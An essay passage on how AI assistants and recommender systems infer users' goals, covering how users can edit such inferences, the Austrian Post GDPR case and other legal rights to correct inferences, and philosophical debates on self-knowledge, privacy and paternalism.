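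None of these buttons shows users what YouTube has inferred about them. Instagram went further in December 2025, when it introduced Your Algorithm in the United States, starting with Reels, its short videos. The feature lists topics Instagram thinks the user is interested in, and the user can ask to see more or less of a topic or type in a new one. Users can therefore object to an inference directly instead of rejecting one video after another.

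A topic such as "home renovation" is still far from a goal, and a user who removes it doesn't know whether Instagram has deleted the inference or is only showing fewer videos on the subject. Researchers could test whether such an edit lasts by giving pairs of accounts the same viewing history, removing a topic from one account in each pair, and comparing their recommendations over several weeks while both occasionally watch videos on that topic.

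### Four things called editing

A program that lets people "edit" a goal may be offering any of four things:

- **Changing the label** alters the words on the screen. If the person planning a move renames "wants a cheaper city" as "wants a settled home" but the program goes on sorting cities by rent, only the label has changed.
- **Changing the stored inference** alters what the program uses, so it begins to consider schools.
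- **Preventing the inference from returning** means that another evening of comparing rents doesn't restore the old goal.
- **Undoing earlier decisions** deals with what the program has already done because of the mistake, such as removing expensive cities from a shortlist or writing to landlords.

The cases differ in how many of these they offer:

| Case | Label | Stored inference | Return of the inference | Earlier decisions |
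|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr Collins | Students set their own level | Students can change the program's level by passing a test | Later mistakes can lower it again | Not undone |
| YourNews | Users remove or add keywords | Changes at once | A removed keyword stays out, but related words can enter | Re-sorts the current list |
| YouTube's buttons | No inference shown | Users can't see whether it changes | Partly prevented, judging by later recommendations | Not undone |
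| Instagram's topics | Users change the list | Users can't see whether it changes | Unclear | Not undone |
| ChatGPT's memory | Users correct the summary | Changes in part | Possible while the old chats remain | Not undone |
| Tempo | Users rewrite goals | Changes, and limits later inferences | Forbidden, but a reworded version may get through | Reorganises goals, but doesn't undo advice |

To stop a rejected inference from returning, the program has to keep a record of the rejection. If it deletes every trace of "wants a cheaper city", it can't recognise the same mistake next week. People who reject an inference because it is private may not want even that record kept, so they would have to choose between deleting everything and preventing the inference from returning.

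Undoing decisions is harder still. Kay's models can trace a belief back to its sources, and a program would need similar links from each belief to the actions it led to. It could then restore the missing cities to the shortlist and draft corrections to the landlords. But the person would still have lost the month they spent reading about the wrong places, and their clicks from that month would remain in the record as apparent evidence for the old goal.

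### The work of checking a growing profile

All this assumes that people look at their profiles. In a field trial of the first version of Tutor, 113 students registered, 29% of them explored how the program adapted to them, and 27% of those, about nine people, checked what it had included or left out. YourNews kept separate profiles of short-term and long-term interests for each of its eight subjects, so a regular reader could accumulate up to 1,600 keyword entries.

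Language models produce far more inferences to check. Monteiro and colleagues' software drew about two from every message to ChatGPT. At that rate, someone who sent 20 messages a day would accumulate about 280 inferences a week. Spending ten seconds on each would take about 47 minutes. Many would be duplicates or trivial, but the person would have to read them to find that out.

Merging similar inferences gives users a shorter list to edit. Tempo showed its users about five goals on average, with the evidence underneath, which is close to Kay's combination of an overview and details. But a short summary can hide a mistake that a longer list would reveal, and correcting the summary doesn't necessarily correct everything beneath it.

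A program could also check an inference with the user only when it is about to affect what the program does. Checking is worthwhile if the expected loss, which is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do, outweighs the time and effort of the check. Suppose an inference has a 10% chance of being wrong and checking it takes ten seconds. If a mistake would waste an hour of apartment hunting, the expected loss is six minutes, so the program should check. If a mistake would only lead to a minute of unwanted music, the expected loss is six seconds, which is less time than the check would take.

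This calculation requires a reliable estimate of how likely the program is to be wrong, and the General User Model's confidence scores were a poor guide to that. It would also miss inferences that people object to even if no program ever acts on them. Someone who doesn't want a record of their wish to leave a partner would still have to search the profile for it, or know in advance to keep the subject out of their chats.

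## Austrian Post and the legal right to correct an inference

In one of the main European lawsuits over an inferred preference, an Austrian lawyer sued Österreichische Post, the national postal service, over a record that nobody had acted on. He had asked the company what data it held about him and learned that it had recorded him as having a high affinity for the Freedom Party (FPÖ), a right-wing populist party. The company told him it had not sold this information, because he had put his name on a list of people who refuse advertising mail. According to VKI's *EuGH stärkt Verbraucherrechte im Datenschutz* (2023), a press release from an Austrian consumer association, he found the label shameful and damaging to his reputation, and he wanted €1,000 in compensation.

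### Party affinities for 2.2 million people

Austrian Post inferred the lawyer's political affinity from group statistics, without observing what he did. The company sold addresses to advertisers, and from 2017 it had polling firms ask people anonymously about their age, education, income, place of residence and interest in election advertising. It used this information to divide the population into marketing groups, then used the surveys and regional election results to estimate how likely each group was to want advertising from each of five parties. It assigned a group's estimates to everyone in it and stored them beside each person's name and address as levels from "very low" to "very high". The lawyer's "high affinity" therefore meant roughly that people like him in similar places were often interested in the FPÖ.

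The Austrian data protection authority began investigating in January 2019, after press reports, and ordered the company to stop a month later. That October it fined the company €18 million. The EDPB's *Administrative criminal proceedings of the Austrian data protection authority against Österreichische Post* (2019), a notice from the board of European data protection authorities, adds that the fine also covered the use of data on how often people received parcels and moved house.

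Austrian Post's main defence was that it held no information about any individual. The GDPR applies only to personal data, information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The company argued that its figures described anonymous groups and were at most a guess about any one member. If such figures were personal data, it said, publishing election results would be illegal too, since anyone could use them to guess how a particular person had voted. According to a summary on Mondaq, another argument in the dispute was that the probabilities were mere marketing classifications because nobody could rectify them (the GDPR's term for correcting inaccurate data).

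Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the VwGH (2021), rejected the company's defence. Unlike election results, which don't attribute a vote to anybody, Austrian Post's data attached a probability to each person's name, and the company sold it so that parties could treat people differently. The court held that opinions, motives and wishes are personal data, and so are statistical probabilities that assess an identifiable person, whether or not the assessment is true. On this reading, an inference that someone "wants a stable home for the family" is personal data even if a program gives it a confidence of only 0.3, and even if it is wrong.

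The court also decided that the affinities revealed political opinions, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most data. Austrian Post had argued that data a person did not supply can't reveal their opinions. The VwGH agreed with an earlier ruling by Austria's Supreme Court that people can suffer discrimination for views others suspect them of holding. A low score also counted, because rejecting a party or being indifferent to it is a political attitude too.

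### Compensation for being offended

The Supreme Court had already confirmed the lawyer's injunction against the company. Lower courts had refused him compensation because they found his feelings were not serious enough, so the Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the GDPR allowed such a threshold.

The Court of Justice ruled in May 2023, in case C-300/21, that a person seeking compensation must show that a company broke the GDPR and that the infringement harmed them (*Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right*, 2023). The harm can be emotional and doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. Each country's courts decide how much to award.

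The court rejected the advice of its Advocate General, who had seen no problem with a threshold. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had criticised that advice in *Legal Analysis*, arguing that being put on a list of likely supporters of an extremist party is at least as disturbing as being called a Nazi in public, for which courts already award damages. He also thought reasonable awards would rarely exceed a few hundred euros. At that level, few people would sue over one mistaken inference unless a consumer group or specialist firm brought many claims together.

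### Seven years to settle the fine

The fine took longer to resolve. On 26 November 2020 the Federal Administrative Court upheld the order to stop processing party affinities. It overturned the €18 million fine the same day, according to Post & Parcel's *Austrian Data Protection Authority impose fine of EUR 9.5 million*. The law firm CMS attributes this to a formal error. The authority appealed, and the VwGH waited for the Court of Justice to clarify when a company is liable for breaking the GDPR, in a case about the German company Deutsche Wohnen.

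According to GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling*, the VwGH sent the case back, and in December 2024 the lower court set a new fine of €16 million. The company appealed again, and in June 2026 the VwGH reduced the fine to €13 million, or about €6 for each of the 2.2 million people the company had profiled.

The final ruling found gross negligence but gave the company some credit because its data protection staff had examined the affinities beforehand. The staff wrongly concluded that the affinities were not personal data (VwGH, 2026), so they never asked whether the affinities needed the stricter protection for political opinions.

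The lawyer won his injunction because the company had no consent to process political opinions, and none of these rulings depended on whether it had guessed his correctly. Someone whose career goal was wrongly inferred can't count on the same argument, because the GDPR doesn't give career plans the special protection it gives political opinions. They are more likely to have to argue that the inference is inaccurate.

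### "This user is changing career to software engineering"

Suppose an accountant spends several weeks asking an assistant about Python, a programming language. The assistant stores the sentence "this user is changing career to software engineering". She denies it, because she is only automating her own spreadsheets. The GDPR gives her several rights, each with a different burden of proof:

| Right | What she can demand | Who has to show what |
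|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of the inference, with its purpose, source and recipients | To refuse a request as unfounded or excessive, the company has to show that it is |
| Rectification (Article 16) | Correction of inaccurate data, or an added statement if the data are incomplete | She gives evidence of the mistake, and the company must be able to show that it keeps data accurate |
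| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion, for instance if the company no longer needs the data or processed them unlawfully | She identifies a ground, and the company shows that any exception applies |
| Restriction (Article 18) | A halt to most uses while the company checks a disputed inference | She only has to contest its accuracy |
| Objection (Article 21) | An end to processing that the company justifies by its own legitimate interests | She gives reasons from her own situation, and the company must show compelling grounds to continue |
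| Automated decisions (Article 22) | Human review of a decision that software made alone and that seriously affects her | The company has to show that a contract, a law or her explicit consent allows such a decision |

Her right to object is strongest against direct marketing. If the company used the inference to send her advertisements for programming courses, she could stop this without giving a reason. But if the company stores the inference on the grounds that it's necessary for the service she signed up for, she can't use this right. She would instead have to argue that the assistant can provide the service without information about her career plans, and ask the company to erase the inference.

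Article 22 might help her if her employer's software used the mistaken inference to predict that she would resign and rejected her for promotion without a person considering the case. It would not help if the mistake only led the assistant to explain things with examples from software companies. In its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice applied Article 22 to companies that only supply a score, if whoever receives the score relies heavily on it. The assistant's company could therefore be responsible for an automated decision even if the employer's software rejected her.

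### Seeing the conclusion and the reasons for it

People can't dispute an inference they have never seen, so in practice they first need access to it. The lawyer's case began with an access request. In another case, Austrian Post disclosed only after the claimant sued that it had assigned him a probability of being "conservative", according to a ruling in the legal database JUSLINE.

For some years it was unclear whether this right covered a company's conclusions as well as the facts behind them. In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to read the internal notes in which officials analysed their cases. The Court of Justice held that the facts about them in the notes were personal data but that the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that applicants couldn't check a legal analysis for accuracy and have it rectified, and that giving them access would serve openness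 in government more than privacy. If that reasoning applied to every analysis, a company could show the accountant her questions about Python and withhold what it had concluded from them.

In *Nowak* (2017), by contrast, the Court of Justice decided that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were both his personal data. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. Information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect, and the examiner's comments evaluated Nowak's performance and could affect his career. The court added that information is still personal data even if the rights of access and rectification are awkward to apply to it.

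The two judgments are compatible if *YS* concerns how officials apply the law and *Nowak* concerns evaluations of a person. The VwGH read them this way when Austrian Post relied on *YS*. "This user is changing career" is an evaluation of the accountant, so she should be able to see it. In *F.F.* (2023), the Court of Justice said personal data include information a company produces by processing other data, such as an assessment of someone's creditworthiness. The law firm Loyens & Loeff points out that the same judgment doesn't generally entitle people to copies of whole documents, although they may need extracts to understand their data.

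Seeing the conclusion doesn't tell the accountant how the assistant reached it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the credit agency had used her data to reach that result. She had to be able to understand the explanation and contest the decision, so a complicated formula would not be enough. The agency might meet this requirement by telling her how the outcome would have changed if her data had been different. If it claimed part of the explanation was a trade secret, it had to show the material to a regulator or court, which would weigh its interests against hers.

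A similar explanation would help the accountant. If she learned that one question about programmers' salaries had changed the assistant's conclusion, she could explain that she had asked it for a nephew. But the judgment applies to automated decisions with serious effects, and most stored goals don't lead to such decisions. Tempo's hierarchy lets users open a goal and see the behaviour it was inferred from, which is more than the law clearly requires for an ordinary inference.

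### Whether a goal can be "inaccurate"

To have the sentence rectified, the accountant must show that it is inaccurate. Under *Nowak*, whether data is accurate depends on why someone holds it. A candidate can't have wrong answers corrected after an exam, because the script is meant to record what the candidate knew that day, mistakes included. But the script would be inaccurate if the examiners had mixed it up with someone else's.

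*Deldits* (C-247/23), from March 2025, is the closest the Court of Justice has come to requiring the correction of something that a person knows better than the record-keeper. An Iranian refugee in Hungary had obtained asylum because of his transgender identity, supported by medical certificates. The asylum register nevertheless listed him as female, and the authorities refused to change this without proof of surgery. The court held that the authorities had to correct inaccurate data about gender identity, and that accuracy depends on the purpose of the register. They could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence reasonably needed to establish the mistake, but not for proof of surgery.

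If an assistant stores the accountant's goals to help her pursue them, their accuracy depends on what she is trying to do. No document could prove that she is not planning a new career, so asking for one would be unreasonable, and her clear denial should normally be enough. This goes well beyond *Deldits*, where the refugee had medical certificates and a lasting identity, whereas a person's plans can change in a week. I know of no basis for saying that the judgment settled the point.

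The answer also depends on how the stored sentence is worded. "This user is changing career" is a false claim about the accountant, but "On 3 March the assistant inferred that this user was changing career" is a true record of what the software did, just as Nowak's script was a true record of his mistakes. Correcting that record would make little sense, but the accountant could ask the company to add a statement that the inference was wrong, or to erase the record as unnecessary.

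"There is a 70% chance that this user is changing career" is harder to classify. European data protection authorities discussed a similar case in their 2018 guidelines on profiling, in which a medical computer system places a patient in a group that is likely to develop heart disease. The profile is not necessarily inaccurate even if the patient never develops the disease, because it only indicates a higher risk. The authorities still thought that the patient could add a statement, for instance one based on a more advanced system that used more information.

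A probability can nevertheless be wrong in ways that a court could recognise. The company may have used another person's chats or made a mistake in the calculation, or its 70% predictions may come true only 40% of the time. It may also have failed to take account of the denial. Assume that 5% of people who are changing career would deny it, compared with 90% of people who are not. By Bayes' rule, the probability after her denial is

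(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.11

The GDPR requires companies to keep data up to date where necessary, so the accountant could argue that the 70% estimate became inaccurate when she replied, even if it was sound before. The argument is stronger for a career goal than for heart disease, because patients can't tell by introspection whether they will fall ill. It would also stop a company from avoiding correction by putting "probably" in front of every inference.

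Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue in *Opinions can be incorrect (in our opinion)!* (2020) that the GDPR's accuracy rule applies to opinions. The British regulator is more cautious, advising that a record clearly presented as opinion may be hard to call inaccurate just because the person it describes disagrees with it. Under that approach, the accountant might get her denial added beside the inference, much as Mr Collins kept the student's view beside its own.

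### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt called inferences "economy class" personal data. They argued that people could obtain and correct the data behind an assessment but had little power to challenge the assessment itself. They proposed a new right for high-risk inferences, meaning those that are hard to verify, feed into important decisions, and either invade privacy or could damage a reputation.

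Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data were an acceptable basis for it and why the inference was relevant to the purpose or decision. The company would also have to show that its data and methods were accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

This would shift much of the burden of proof from the accountant to the company, which would have to justify treating questions about Python as evidence of a career change. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof suggests that this is the right requirement, because a goal can be inferred from behaviour only with assumptions about how people pursue goals. The proposal would require companies to state and defend those assumptions.

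Companies could object that the GDPR already requires them to process data fairly, keep it accurate and assess risky profiling in advance, so a further right would add paperwork and put trade secrets at risk. The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has since provided part of the explanation that Wachter and Mittelstadt wanted, and a way to handle trade secrets. But it covers automated decisions, and a company can draw damaging inferences about someone long before it makes such a decision.

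A reasonable inference can still be wrong. A method that correctly identifies career changers 80% of the time may pass a test of statistical reliability and still give one person in five a goal they don't have. The accountant would therefore still need a right to correct the inference about her. The restriction to important decisions would probably also exclude most of what an assistant infers about its users' lives. Courts would also have to decide which inferences are "acceptable", a question on which people often disagree.

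### California

California's privacy law explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to profile a consumer's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. In March 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, published an opinion that consumers are entitled to see these inferences when they ask a business what it knows about them. His examples included "homeowner" and "likely voter". The business must disclose inferences even if it generated them itself or drew them from public records, but it need not reveal the algorithm behind them. The opinion is not binding on courts, but it directly answers the question that Austrian Post spent years litigating.

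A consumer who can see an inference can't necessarily have it removed. The law's right to deletion covers information that the business collected from the consumer, which may not include conclusions the business reached itself. But since 2023, Californians have had a right to correct inaccurate information. Under the state's regulations, a business can refuse a correction if the information is more likely than not to be accurate, given all the circumstances. If a company ignored the accountant's denial, it would put the probability that its inference was accurate at 70% and refuse her request. Taking her denial into account would lower that probability to 11%, and the company would have to agree.

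### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to reduce the cost of complying with EU rules on data, cookies and AI (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). An earlier, leaked draft would have limited the special protection for sensitive data to data that directly reveal a sensitive characteristic. This change would have removed most of that protection from inferences such as party affinities, but the Commission left it out of the published proposal.

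The published version would still have narrowed the definition of personal data. Information would not count as personal for a company that could not reasonably identify the person, even if another company could. A list of goals attached to a code number instead of a name might then have fallen outside the GDPR for whoever received it. The member states agreed their negotiating position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name. Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that their position weakens data protection and opens personal data to AI training.

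As of early December 2026, the Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament, so its position is not law and the existing GDPR continues to apply.

The Commission also proposed letting companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. In November, netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page reported on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. Under such a rule, a driver who wants evidence for a pay dispute would be in a weaker position than the Austrian lawyer, who wanted to know what the postal service had recorded about him. But a company could dispute either person's purpose, and would then be making another inference about that person's goals.

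## Who should have the last word on what a person wants

Data protection law can make a company correct a goal it has wrongly inferred about a person, but somebody first has to decide whether the person's word or the record of their behaviour counts for more. Philosophers have long argued about the broader question of why people usually take one another's word about their own minds, and when they shouldn't.

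Zhao and colleagues give the example of a student who has an overdue assignment on sorting and a newspaper article to write. She gets a chatbot to do her homework, but she also asks it how an undergraduate can get into computer science research and says she wants to learn the subject. An assistant that only followed her habits would help her hand over more of her homework. Zhao and colleagues' software instead infers that she loves learning but has too many commitments, and offers to protect time for study in her calendar.

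The student is fictional, but one participant received a similar insight, that she "aspires to deeply engage with academic material" and relies on AI when time is short. She was the participant on spring break, when observation is a poor guide to how someone studies.

Other explanations fit the fictional student's behaviour equally well. She may care mainly about her grade, and say she wants to learn because students are supposed to. Or she may want to learn parts of the subject that this assignment doesn't cover.

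### Making up one's mind

In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, Richard Moran (2004) defends the person's authority by distinguishing two kinds of question people ask about their own minds. A theoretical question, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", has an answer to discover, while a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", has no answer until the person decides.

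Moran thinks beliefs often work like decisions. Someone who wonders whether she believes her neighbours own a dog normally thinks about the neighbours, not her own past behaviour. She can do this because her conclusion about the dog settles what she believes. Anyone else who weighs the same evidence can only recommend a belief to her. Likewise, software may correctly predict that the student will hand over her next assignment, but only she can decide to do the assignment herself.

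Wanting to learn is vaguer than a belief or a decision, so the argument needs extending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026) describes two ways to extend it. Victoria McGeer argues that people who say what they want commit themselves to acting accordingly, so someone who says "I want to go to the beach" is obliged to go when there is a chance, or to admit to having changed their mind. Akeel Bilgrami holds that having a commitment involves being prepared to criticise oneself for failing to live up to it, and to try to do better. If the student is annoyed with herself for using the chatbot and starts the next assignment earlier, her annoyance is evidence that she wanted to learn, and her lapse doesn't prove otherwise.

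Moran doesn't claim that people are always right about themselves. In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* (2004), he calls the capacity behind this authority "partial, fragile, and imperfect". The authority holds only as far as a person's reasons determine their attitudes, and sometimes deliberation is just a well-meaning story people tell themselves. He also discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, who has resolved to stop. The gambler has to be realistic about his record, but if he only predicts that he will relapse, he is avoiding the decision. The student's remark that she always leaves things late could be both an accurate forecast and an excuse.

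Moya (2006), in *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility*, objects that this account seems circular for beliefs people reach by deliberating, and fits poorly with beliefs they acquire in other ways. The second objection matters more for goals, since few people reason their way into wanting a secure home. Moran had already accepted that people form most of their attitudes without deliberating, and claimed only that they can settle a question by reasoning when it comes up. But in settling it, the student may form a new goal instead of reporting one she already had. That would be a problem for researchers checking what they inferred about her last month, though not for an assistant planning how to help her next month.

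On Moran's view, the assistant should record "wants to learn the subject" as the student's commitment, and separately record her use of the chatbot as a fact about how well she has kept that commitment. When the next assignment arrives, the assistant should ask whether she wants to work through the problem or get a finished answer, and do as she decides. It could remind her that she usually runs out of time, but it should not treat that pattern as her real choice.

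### Evidence against a person's own account

In *Self-Ignorance*, Eric Schwitzgebel accepts that people can reliably say whether they prefer vanilla ice cream to chocolate, but doubts that they know their central values nearly as well. He sincerely says, for example, that he values family over work, yet he leaves home early, returns late and is more elated by his growing prestige than by his son's successes at school.

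Schwitzgebel imagines Ralph, a philosophy professor who argues with conviction that men and women are equally intelligent but is more surprised when a woman makes an insightful comment than when a man does. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be wrong to say either that Ralph believes this or that he doesn't, because what people believe and value shows in their whole pattern of actions, feelings and assumptions, and Ralph's pattern is mixed. Ralph has no special authority about this pattern, and he may even be a worse judge of it than his colleagues because he doesn't want to see himself as sexist.

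The student has a similar reason to misjudge herself, since wanting to learn is more flattering than wanting a grade. People also generalise badly about their own thoughts. Schwitzgebel cites research by the psychologist Russell Hurlburt, who asked people at random moments what they were thinking. Someone might often report angry thoughts about their children when asked, yet sincerely deny having such thoughts in general. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2007) goes further, arguing that people make gross errors even about their current experience, but the case against the student doesn't depend on this.

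Some of the older evidence against self-knowledge is weaker than it once looked. Timothy Wilson, who co-authored the 1977 stocking study with Nisbett, later wrote that their argument was wrong about responses that people consciously cause (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The student's decision to enrol in the course is probably one of those responses.

Schwitzgebel's argument also does not favour software that sees only a screen, because his evidence includes spontaneous emotions and what people do when nobody is checking. A screenshot shows the student pasting in a question, but not whether she feels relieved or ashamed.

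In *Knowing Yourself*, Quassim Cassam agrees that people have to infer their own values from evidence and can get them wrong, but he rejects the idea that behaviour is their only evidence. He describes Woody, who spends a lot of time at work filing and labelling documents. Woody might do this because he is fastidious or because he is afraid of his boss. His colleagues can go only on what he does and says, but Woody also notices his own dismay when he pictures his teenagers' bedrooms. He still has to interpret that feeling, but nobody else has it as evidence unless he tells them.

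Cassam also uses the philosopher David Lewis's suggestion that to value something is to desire to desire it. On this view, a student who wishes she found sorting algorithms more interesting values learning about them, even if tonight she desires only to be finished and her chatbot history would show only that desire.

Schwitzgebel's view implies that the assistant should record that the student's attitude is mixed, along with the behaviour on each side. She hands over her homework when deadlines are close, but asks about research when she doesn't have to. Cassam's view also gives the assistant a reason to ask her how she would feel about passing the course without being able to write a sorting program. If the software's explanation is right and she has simply been too busy, she should do more of her own work in quiet weeks. If she doesn't, the assistant should become less confident that time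 is the problem. Until then, it should offer hints as well as answers, and avoid rearranging her calendar around a goal she may not have.

### Working out the goal together

"Learning the subject" could mean passing the exam, becoming a good programmer or understanding enough to do research. The student may never have chosen between these, in which case there is no precise goal for her or the software to get right. Some philosophers think that how people describe their own attitudes partly determines what those attitudes are. Moran agrees that this happens, but says that interpretation alone can't explain it, because the person also has to make up their mind.

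In *Precis of Talking to Our Selves*, John Doris accepts that people are remarkably ignorant of themselves but denies that this prevents them from acting responsibly. He argues that they manage to live by their values through conversation with others. Sapkota and colleagues apply a similar idea to software, regarding strivings as interpretations that can help people understand themselves, not as objective records of their goals. One participant said that a version of Tempo described them in terms they would never have used but perhaps should in future.

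On this view, the assistant should record the student's goal as unsettled and list the possible interpretations with the evidence for each. It might ask why she reads about research but hands over her sorting assignments. Suppose she answers, after some thought, that she wants to do research on language and sees no use for sorting. The assistant could point out that language research takes a lot of programming. She might then settle on "learning enough programming to do language research", which neither she nor the assistant had proposed. The assistant would save the new wording, help her with the exercises that serve this goal, and ask her later whether it still fits. Whether it should complete graded homework depends on the course's rules, whatever she wants.

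Agreement doesn't make every interpretation true, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Kate, who believes her therapist when he wrongly tells her that she distrusts her mother. She still trusts her mother as much as before. An assistant could mislead the student in the same way, since experiments have shown that a machine's feedback can change what people believe about themselves. A joint account helps fill in a vague goal, but it still has to fit the student's feelings and behaviour when the assistant isn't suggesting the words.

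### When a belief wrongs someone

All these approaches assume that it is acceptable to infer the student's goals. Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder (2019) give a reason to doubt this in *Doxastic Wronging*, which is about wronging people by what one believes about them. They imagine a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for eight months and goes to a reception without drinking. A guest spills wine on their sleeve, and at home their spouse smells it and concludes that they have relapsed. The spouse has good evidence, but the belief is hurtful even if the spouse never acts on it. Basu and Schroeder argue that the belief needs more evidence to be justified because of the moral harm such a mistake would do.

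Suppose the software infers that the student doesn't care about learning and only pretends to. Her chatbot history might support this well. If she is actually struggling to keep up, she could reasonably feel wronged when she reads the inference. A company that stores it, or a tutor who accepts it, might wrong her, even if software can't wrong anyone in this way because it has no beliefs.

Critics can reply that beliefs should follow the evidence, and that refusing to notice a problem is sometimes unkind. A spouse who ignored every sign of a relapse would be no help, and neither would a tutor who never noticed that a student had stopped doing her own work. The objection is therefore a strong reason to be careful about judging the student's character, but only a weak reason to ignore her behaviour. Knowing that she used the chatbot for four assignments is enough for the tutor to start a conversation,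 but concluding that she doesn't care about learning should require much more evidence, including her own explanation.

### When a correct inference is still intrusive

People can object to an inference on privacy grounds even when they know it is accurate, as some ChatGPT users did, so more evidence would not answer their objection. One of Zhao and colleagues' insights was that a participant often judged himself by external measures, based on his habits of checking Instagram likes, competitive coding rankings and his peers' salaries. He knew about each habit but had never connected them. Someone who consents to a program recording this activity hasn't necessarily agreed to let it infer what makes them insecure.

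Zhao and colleagues recognise that people may dislike being "perceived" in this way, especially when an insight sounds critical. They suggest that future systems should judge when it is appropriate to draw an insight. But a system may have to analyse behaviour to detect that it is too sensitive to analyse. Sapkota and colleagues suggest letting people choose which parts of their lives a system may interpret, so the student could include her coursework and exclude her messages to friends.

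A defender of these systems could reply that an inference harms nobody's privacy if only the person it describes ever sees it. Some people want this kind of insight. Several of Zhao and colleagues' participants asked for copies of theirs, and one joked about sending hers to her husband. This is a good defence of a private tool that people choose to use and can erase, but it doesn't cover an assistant whose records a university or employer can read. Even a private insight can be unwelcome to someone who never asked for it.

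### Help or interference

A third worry is paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. If the assistant refused to write the student's homework because it had inferred that she really wanted to learn, it would be replacing her judgment with its own. It might also be wrong about what is good for her, just as Zhao and colleagues' system was wrong about the participant who liked cooking with friends.

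But an assistant that simply follows the student's habits isn't neutral either. Each assignment it finishes for the student makes the next one harder to do without help, because later work builds on earlier material. Zhao and colleagues cite research showing that systems that optimise for clicks, viewing time or likes can leave users worse off. If designers ignore people's goals to avoid paternalism, they harm users, and probably most of all those who find it hardest to resist a habit.

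The assistant can avoid both problems by making an offer the student is free to refuse. It could suggest that she spend half an hour on the sorting problem before seeing a solution, and explain that this is because she said she wanted to learn. If she declines, it should help her as it otherwise would have. Repeated offers can become nagging, so she should also be able to turn them off. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that users edit an agent's proposals or supply the initial idea themselves.

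### A market in intentions

An assistant may also understand a person's goals well and use that understanding for someone else's benefit. In *Beware the Intention Economy*, Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn (2024) warn of a market in which companies infer what people intend to do, influence those intentions and sell access to them. Online advertisers, who have mostly competed for people's attention, would then compete to influence plans that people are still forming. People explain their plans to chatbots in ordinary language, and a chatbot can adapt its replies to each person. It might, for instance, remember that a user felt overworked and offer to book a cinema ticket. OpenAI's advertising system, which already considers what a user seems to be trying to do, is a limited step in this direction.

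A company that knew the student was behind and that she hoped for a research career could sell her tutoring or a faster homework service. It might earn more by keeping her anxious than by helping her catch up. Yun and colleagues call a related danger "weaponized empathy": the same memory and knowledge of a person's values that make an assistant feel helpful can also make it better at persuading them.

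The same inference can often serve either purpose. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a social media filter could show fewer boastful posts to someone who tends to compare themselves with others. An advertiser could use that tendency to sell them a course on getting promoted. In his 2012 book *The Intention Economy*, Doc Searls used the phrase more hopefully, for a market in which customers announce what they want and sellers compete to provide it. A student who tells several tutors what she needs and chooses the best offer gains from making her goal known.

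Banning goal inference would prevent some manipulation, but it would also remove this kind of help, and companies could still use people's clicks to steer them. Restricting how companies use an inferred goal would be better, for instance by requiring separate permission for advertising. Many users would probably refuse, given how uncomfortable they are with advertisers using such inferences. Companies that depend on advertising have a reason to make refusing difficult, so this restriction probably needs to be a legal requirement.

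### Deciding what a system acts on

A person can have the right to decide what an assistant does even if they are not the best judge of what is true. Patients can refuse an operation even if the surgeon is right that it would help them. Some philosophers explain people's authority about their own minds in a similar way, as a social norm rather than a sign of superior knowledge. On their view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone who answers "I believe that it's raining" with "no, you don't" has normally misunderstood how such conversations work.

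Sapkota and colleagues want the person to have the final say over how a system represents them. This is easier to justify than a claim that the person is always right, and it doesn't require settling the dispute between Moran and Schwitzgebel. It does require the assistant to keep different kinds of entry apart. For the student, these might be:

| Entry | Example | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
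| Behaviour | The chatbot wrote four of her last five assignments | Correct factual mistakes or delete the entry |
| Inference | She may care more about the grade than about learning | Dispute or delete it without having to prove it wrong |
| Instruction | Help me learn the material | Set it and change it whenever she likes |

If a student tells her assistant to treat her as someone who wants to learn, it should do so even if it is 90% confident that she wants something else. It may tell her about the conflict, since she might want to know. But it should not treat her instruction as proof that its inference was wrong. If it did, it would learn to infer whatever goals sound best when people are asked, and it would count those flattering inferences as accurate. Her authority covers only her own assistant, so she can't require her lecturer to believe that she wants to learn.

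She may also disagree with herself. In September she might tell the assistant never to write code for her until she has tried the problem, and at eleven at night before a deadline she might tell it to ignore that rule. She had more time to think in September, but by that night she knows about the deadline and has to live with the result. The assistant could let her choose in September how hard the rule should be to break, and it doesn't need to work out which of the two wishes is right. She might, for example, have it wait ten minutes before writing any code. If she still wants the finished answer after the wait, that is her decision.
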